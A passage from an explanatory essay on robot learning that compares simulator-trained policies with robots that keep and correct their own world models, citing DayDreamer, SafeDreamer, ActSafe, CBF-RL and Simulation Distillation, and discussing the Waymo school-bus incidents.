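| No test had a car waiting at a stopped school bus | The tests missed the situation, however accurate the simulator was |
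| The software waited correctly in simulation | The simulator differed from the road in some way that mattered |
| The software drove off in simulation too | The simulator worked, and Waymo overlooked or accepted the result |

Engineers could help separate the first two explanations by reconstructing the real encounters in closed-loop simulation and running the faulty software many times in each one. If the software passed the bus about as often as it had on the road, the simulator could have revealed the fault, and the tests were incomplete. If it almost always waited, the simulation was too easy in some way, perhaps in how the simulated bus or the traffic around it behaved.

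Regulators would also need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered before and after the fix, and how many they passed. Suppose the cars passed 10 of 1,000 buses before the fix and 20 of 20,000 after it. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though it had cut the rate by 90 percent. If they instead passed 20 of 2,000 afterwards, the rate would not have changed. These counts would be a good starting point for NHTSA's query, which is meant to determine what caused the later incidents.

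## Robots that learn and keep their own world model

Waymo's cars keep a component that predicts what other road users will do, but they don't use the simulator on the road. Some robots learn a whole world model from their own experience and keep it. Comparing them with simulator-trained agents means separating two questions that are easy to confuse, who made the model and when the agent uses it. *robot future*, an essay on robot learning, describes training in a simulator as arguably the same idea as model-based learning, except that people built the model.

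### Who made the model and when the agent uses it

Degrave and colleagues trained their plasma controller on FGE, a hand-written model, and then ran the controller without it. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (Zhang, Howell and colleagues, 2025) also uses a hand-written model, the physics engine MuJoCo, but keeps using it while the robot walks. In *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), a four-legged robot learns a model from its own movements and trains its policy in that model. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) also learns its model, and some versions use it to plan every action.

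| | Used only to train the policy | Also used for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | FGE, for controlling plasma | MuJoCo, for a walking humanoid |
| Learned from data | DayDreamer's model, for a walking quadruped | SafeDreamer's model, in the versions that plan |

A robot may also carry a world model without using it to plan, that is, to compare possible actions. The robot in DayDreamer keeps its model because it goes on learning, and it continues to retrain its policy inside that model.

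Zhang and colleagues' program plans with a hand-written model and needs no training. Fifty times a second, it simulates its current plan a short way ahead from the robot's present state and calculates how small changes to the motor commands would affect the outcome. It adjusts the plan, and the robot carries out the first part before the next plan arrives. With this method, a Unitree Go1 quadruped walked on its hind legs and a human-sized H1 humanoid trotted on the spot.

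Errors in such a model directly affect the robot's behaviour. With MuJoCo's default contact settings, the simulated feet slid even when the quadruped was just standing, and the planner produced jerky commands that could be dangerous on hardware. Zhang and colleagues changed a setting so that the feet gripped, which doubled the time per planning pass from about 10 to 20 milliseconds. The planner also needs an accurate estimate of the robot's position, which in these experiments came partly from motion-capture cameras.

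### A quadruped that learned to walk on the floor

Wu and colleagues laid a Unitree A1, a quadruped with 12 motors, on its back and let it learn to walk without any simulator. In its world model, one network compresses the sensor readings into a short code, another predicts the next code from the current code and an action, and a third predicts the reward. A fourth turns codes back into sensor readings so that people can see what the model predicts.

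The policy practises inside this model. Each practice run lasts 16 predicted steps, or 0.8 seconds of walking at 20 decisions a second, and a value network estimates the rewards that would follow. Meanwhile the real robot keeps moving, and its new experience improves the model.

The robot learned to roll off its back within five minutes, stand up about 20 minutes later, and walk after about an hour. In the same time, a standard model-free algorithm learned to roll over but not to stand or walk. The comparison uses only one run of each, but the difference is large.

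The robot did all of this learning on a real floor and fell while doing so. Wu and colleagues recorded each time it landed on its back. It wore a protective shell, and a filter smoothed its commands to protect the motors. DayDreamer's model started untrained and had to learn about falling from falls, although Saunders and colleagues had suggested that a good model could predict a disaster the agent had never experienced. Learning from falls is acceptable for a small robot in a shell but not for a full-sized humanoid.

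The robot's advantage came after training, when Wu and colleagues began knocking it over with a large pole. Within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to roll back onto its feet after hard ones. A robot arm had trained after dark to move objects using a camera, and its performance collapsed when the sun rose and cast sharp shadows across the scene. It recovered in about five hours, which was faster than learning from scratch but would be far too slow for a car.

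### Planning every action or only training with the model

SafeDreamer adds a cost predictor to the same kind of world model. The predictor learns from experience which states incur a cost, such as touching an obstacle, and the agent solves a CMDP. Huang and colleagues built three versions, two that plan with the model at each decision and one that uses it only to train a policy. Comparing them is close to a controlled test of whether planning with the model at each decision makes the agent safer.

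The planning versions choose each action like this:

1. The program draws 500 random sequences of 15 actions.
2. The world model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence.
3. The program scales each predicted cost up to a whole episode and keeps the sequences that stay within the budget.
4. If enough sequences pass, the program ranks them by predicted reward. Otherwise, it ranks all of them by predicted cost, lowest first.
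5. It draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process, for six rounds in all. The robot then carries out one action, and planning starts again.

The test in step 3 is

(C / H) × L < b

where C is the predicted cost over the H planned steps, L is the length of the episode and b is the budget. With 15 planned steps, an episode of 1,000 steps and a budget of 2, a sequence passes only if its predicted cost is under 0.03. One predicted collision, at a cost of 1, rules it out. Huang and colleagues did not set the budget to zero because the cost predictor gives small positive values even in safe states, so no plan would have passed.

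One planning version ranks the safe sequences by reward alone. The other also subtracts a penalty for the cost that a separate network predicts after the 15 steps. The training-only version runs the policy through 15-step sequences inside the model and adjusts it to raise the reward while keeping the cost within its limit. Huang and colleagues built this version because some robots don't have time to plan.

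They tested all three on five tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium*, in which simulated robots see only camera images. SafeDreamer brought the cost close to zero. The versions differed mainly in reward:

- In the Button task, where obstacles move about, planning by reward alone earned more than the training-only version. Huang and colleagues suggest that the planner could predict where the obstacles were going.
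- In the Push task, the best technique is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in a box and push. The training-only version found this, but the planning versions had difficulty finding it among a limited number of short sequences.
- In a Goal task with extra obstacles, the version that also penalized later costs was more cautious than the one that looked only at its 15 steps.

Planning helped when the surroundings changed from moment to moment, and training alone helped when the task required a precise skill, but neither was safer overall.

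The training-only version also did well against other methods. It earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also trains its policy inside a learned model, at 94.3 percent lower cost. Huang and colleagues used it for further tests as well, and compared it with DreamerV3, the algorithm it extends, which has no cost predictor:

| Task | Cost charged for | Reward, SafeDreamer | Reward, DreamerV3 | Cost, SafeDreamer | Cost, DreamerV3 |
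|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing | Skidding | 763 | 775 | 0.04 | 580 |
| Formula One track | Hitting barriers | 25.3 | 32.2 | 0.43 | 56.4 |

Avoiding skids cost almost no reward, while avoiding barriers cost about a fifth of it.

A robot can predict the next moments exactly and still steer into a spot it cannot escape. One baseline planned 15 steps ahead with a perfect copy of the simulator, but it had no estimate of what would happen after that and struggled to stay safe in the Button task.

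The comparison does not fully test keeping a world model after training against using one only during training. Every version, including the training-only one, uses the model's networks to summarize what the robot has seen so far, so none works entirely without its model. All versions were also trained and tested in the same simulated world, but keeping the model should help most when the world changes.

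*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) proposes building a learned safety constraint into every step of a plan. It contrasts this with sampling-based planners, the dominant kind, which reject or penalize unsafe plans.

### Exploring only where every model agrees it is safe

SafeDreamer still has to collide with things to learn what a collision costs. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, tried to keep the agent within its budget while it is learning. As also led the work on SPiDR, and both methods measure how much several models disagree. In SPiDR, disagreement between simulators uses up the budget. ActSafe learns its models from the agent's own experience and seeks out disagreement, because that is where new data would teach it most, but only with policies that every model considers safe:

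maximize U(π) subject to C_f(π) ≤ d for every model f

U is the models' uncertainty along the path the policy takes, C_f is the cost that model f predicts, and d is the budget. If the budget is 10 and three models predict costs of 4, 6 and 9 for a new gait, the agent is allowed to try it. If they predict 4, 6 and 12, it is not, even though the average is 7.3. Data from the gaits it is allowed to try may bring the models' predictions closer together, and if the highest then falls below 10, the agent can try the rejected gait. After a set number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and maximizes reward under the same constraint.

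As and colleagues proved that ActSafe stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, as long as its estimate of its own uncertainty is sound and it starts with at least one safe policy. They suggest the safe policy could come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

On two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning, while a version that relied on the average prediction did. ActSafe's caution also lowered its final reward.

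On camera-based tasks, a network with random weights has no information about danger, so As and colleagues gave every method 200,000 steps of free data collection, under 5 percent of the total. After that, ActSafe violated its constraint far less than the other methods did. The training-only version of SafeDreamer generally did worse than LAMBDA in both safety and reward, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues had found. Each team ran the other methods with its own settings, so rankings of the methods deserve some caution.

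### A safety filter that the robot trains with and then leaves behind

The simplest world models can also protect a robot, and Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured what happens when engineers take such a model away. Their method starts with a function h that measures how far the robot is from danger, such as its distance to the nearest obstacle. A filter checks each movement the policy proposes:

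∇h · v ≥ −αh

Here v is the proposed velocity, ∇h · v is the rate at which the distance would change, and α sets how cautious the filter is. With α = 2 per second, a robot 0.5 m from an obstacle may approach it at no more than 1 m per second, and at 0.1 m no faster than 0.2 m per second. If the policy proposes a faster approach, the filter makes the smallest change to the velocity that satisfies the rule. The filter uses a simple model, which assumes that the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity.

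During training, the agent also loses reward whenever the filter has to step in:

penalty = min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|² / σ²) − 1

v_safe is the filter's corrected velocity. If the policy asks to approach at 1.5 m per second where 1 is allowed, the first term is −0.5. With σ = 0.5, the rest comes to −0.63, so the total is −1.13. An action that needs no correction has a penalty of zero.

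Yang and colleagues first used a simulated robot that had to cross a flat area full of obstacles. They trained it in four ways and measured how often it succeeded in 1,000 new layouts:

| Training included | Filter on afterwards | Filter off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

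Removing the filter raised the failure rate of the robot trained with both from 1.0 to 7.3 percent. So the policy had learned to provide most of the filter's protection but not all, even though its training world matched the test world.

The robot trained with the filter alone did far worse without it than one that had never had a filter. It had never experienced the consequences of a bad move, so it did not learn to stop proposing them. The policy learned to act safely without the filter because of the penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty during training raised the final success rate by less than one percentage point, which could be chance, though it also prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. The filter made a clearer difference to the success rate when the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The policy trained with both then succeeded 91.7 percent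 of the time without a filter, compared with 87.6 percent for the one trained with the penalty alone.

The team then trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid in a randomized simulator and ran it on the robot with no filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its operator commanded it into them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high. A policy trained without the method caught its feet on those steps and stumbled. Yang and colleagues did not report hardware success rates or try the filter on the robot, so the evidence for what the filter adds comes only from the flat simulated world, where the filter had exact positions. Noisy sensors make a run-time filter harder to use on a real humanoid, which was one of their reasons for leaving it out.

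### Correcting a simulator's model on the real robot

The strongest robot results of 2026 combine training in a simulator with a world model that the robot keeps. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses a physics simulator to train a world model, which the robot then plans with and corrects.

The method first trains an expert policy in the simulator with full information about the state. It then records many simulated runs in which the expert alternates with worse policies and random disturbances interrupt the movement, so the recordings contain many failures and recoveries. A world model learns from these recordings to predict the next states, the reward and the longer-term value. On the real robot, a planner uses this model to compare many possible action sequences and picks a good one, 50 times a second on a quadruped.

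Levy and colleagues use real data to update only the part of the model that predicts the next state. They reason that a simulator gets the goal of a task right, such as where a peg should go, but gets friction and contact wrong, so they freeze the parts that judge how well the task is going. The robot then learns from real data just by comparing predicted and actual movement, without relearning the whole task.

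The researchers tested a Unitree Go2 robot dog on two sloping panels covered in Teflon, with slippery plastic wrapped around its feet, and on soft foam that their simulator did not include. They also tested a robot arm on inserting pegs and screwing in table legs. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the method typically scored about twice as high as any alternative. Model-free policies that continued to learn on the real robot often lost skills they had gained in the simulator, much as the agents in Pong forgot about the danger zone.

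On the slope, the simulator-trained model predicted that a foot would hold where it actually slipped. After the correction, its prediction error on a run it had not trained on fell to a quarter of its previous level, and the model predicted the slip. The planner then chose different steps.

These tests measured progress and task success but did not count falls or damage separately. The robot also has to gather its data on the slippery surface, starting with a model that is wrong about that surface. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) has the same problem. It fits a learned model to recorded movements of a real legged robot and retrains the policy entirely inside that model, but leaves collecting the recordings safely to future work.

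### Five ways to compare borrowed and carried models

A simulator has a clear advantage when a robot may reach dangerous states during learning. DayDreamer's quadruped fell on a real floor, and ActSafe avoids most violations only if it is given a safe starting point. A model is also worse if its training data contains no dangerous states. When Levy and colleagues trained their model only on the expert's successful runs, the success rate at inserting pegs in simulation fell from 90 to 10 percent. Simulated failures are therefore useful even for a robot that will carry its own model.

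In a state unlike any seen in training, a policy without a model still outputs an action, with no sign that anything is unusual. Carrying a world model may make things worse by giving false reassurance. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a model whose training data never showed a robot entering a certain danger zone. When the model predicted a path into the zone, the predicted robot suddenly jumped to a safe place. A safety check based on that model would have let the robot drive in. The paper proposes making the check account for the model's uncertainty.

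Planning makes this problem more serious because a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted score, and errors in the model can produce high scores. If 500 plans are equally good and the model's score for each is off by a random amount, typically one point, the plan that looks best will on average be overrated by about three points. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that the search pushes the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large and grow with every predicted step.

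*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often plans made with several published world models are adversarial, meaning they succeed only in the model's prediction. In one set of tests, 52, 16 and 7 percent of the final plans were adversarial in the three settings, and settings with more adversarial plans succeeded less often. The simplest fix, keeping actions within normal limits, lowered the first and third rates to 37 and 1 percent but left the second at 16 percent.

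Policies can also exploit errors in a hand-written simulator, as the Tartu cars did on sharp curves. But engineers can watch a finished policy and fix the simulator before deploying the policy. A planner runs a new search for every decision, so it may find a new error in its model while the robot is working.

The best argument for a robot carrying its own world model is that it can adapt after the world changes. The Go2 learned about Teflon in under half an hour and DayDreamer's quadruped adapted to pushes in ten minutes, while the plasma controller on EXL-50U could only keep using a model that no longer matched the machine. A fixed policy with a memory can also adjust, but only to conditions that resemble some of its training. Adapting a carried model takes time and data, however, and the robot may be unsafe in the meantime.

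A robot with a world model can test an action before taking it, even one that nobody foresaw. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this to accidents that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Its filter learns a world model from camera images, identifies the states from which a spill can no longer be avoided, and overrides the robot's policy before the robot reaches them. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user can show such a filter a picture of something to avoid, and the filter treats it as unsafe without further training. A policy deployed without its simulator would need more training to do this. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) aims to give each plan a probabilistic assurance of safety.

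A check does not always need a world model. The backup policy in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* relied on a network that predicts only how close the robot will come to an obstacle. A check is also only as good as its model and its range, as the Button task showed for the planner with the perfect simulator. In CBF-RL's flat world, where the model was essentially correct, keeping the check prevented about six of every seven failures.

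**Ease of inspection.** A learned model, like Waymo's generated scenes, has no friction value for an engineer to check, but people can turn its predictions back into pictures. Wu and colleagues did this for a robot arm and saw an orange ball turn green in one predicted sequence. That error is easy to see, but a picture of a foot gripping a slope looks fine even if the real foot would slip.

Training a model to reconstruct its camera images makes it easier to inspect, but can also make it less useful. When Levy and colleagues added image reconstruction to their robot arm's model, its success at inserting pegs in simulation fell from 90 to 32 percent, perhaps because the model used its capacity on irrelevant visual detail. But when Huang and colleagues removed reconstruction from SafeDreamer's training, its safety costs no longer fell. A policy trained in a hand-written simulator is also hard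 to inspect, because it is a neural network and no easier to read than a learned model.

### Simulators built from scans of real places

The case for borrowing depends on how good simulators can become. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder is highly confident that the winning approach in robotics will be to copy real situations into conventional simulators, train robots there by reinforcement learning, and return them to the real world. He compares robots to language models, which also start by imitating people. In his view, imitation alone leaves both unreliable, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever works. People cannot correct a robot by hand on every new task until it is dependable, so the practice has to happen where trials take little human effort.

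The main doubt about training in simulators is what they leave out. The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with making four-legged walking reliable in many environments. It adds that harder tasks may require engineers to rethink the move from simulation to reality and to simulate more than rigid bodies.

Some companies now model the simulator on the place where the robot will work. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that records a real task, including the robot, its sensors, the objects and human demonstrations, and reconstructs it as an interactive simulation. It then varies the lighting, clutter, object positions, physics and camera angles to make thousands of versions. Policies trained only in these simulations ran on several kinds of physical robot, and the company says they operated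 for hours at a time. Tests in simulation also predicted which policies would do better on hardware and where they would fail. In one demonstration, a two-armed robot packed a box with the same sequence of actions in simulation and in reality, and the objects moved in nearly the same way both times.

World Labs says the policies had no real-world training data, but recordings of the real task went into the simulator, so the robots learned from reality indirectly. A scan also captures shapes and colours more easily than weight or friction. The company acknowledges that weight and friction are often uncertain, and that cables and packaging bend in ways simple models don't capture.

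These simulators don't fit either row of the table exactly, because engineers write some parts and a network learns others. The Waymo World Model is also mixed, since a network generates the scenes but engineers decide which ones to request. In both cases, the robot doesn't keep the model. If the room is rearranged or the floor is waxed, engineers have to scan the room again and retrain the policy, whereas a robot that carries its own model can start correcting that model from its next steps.
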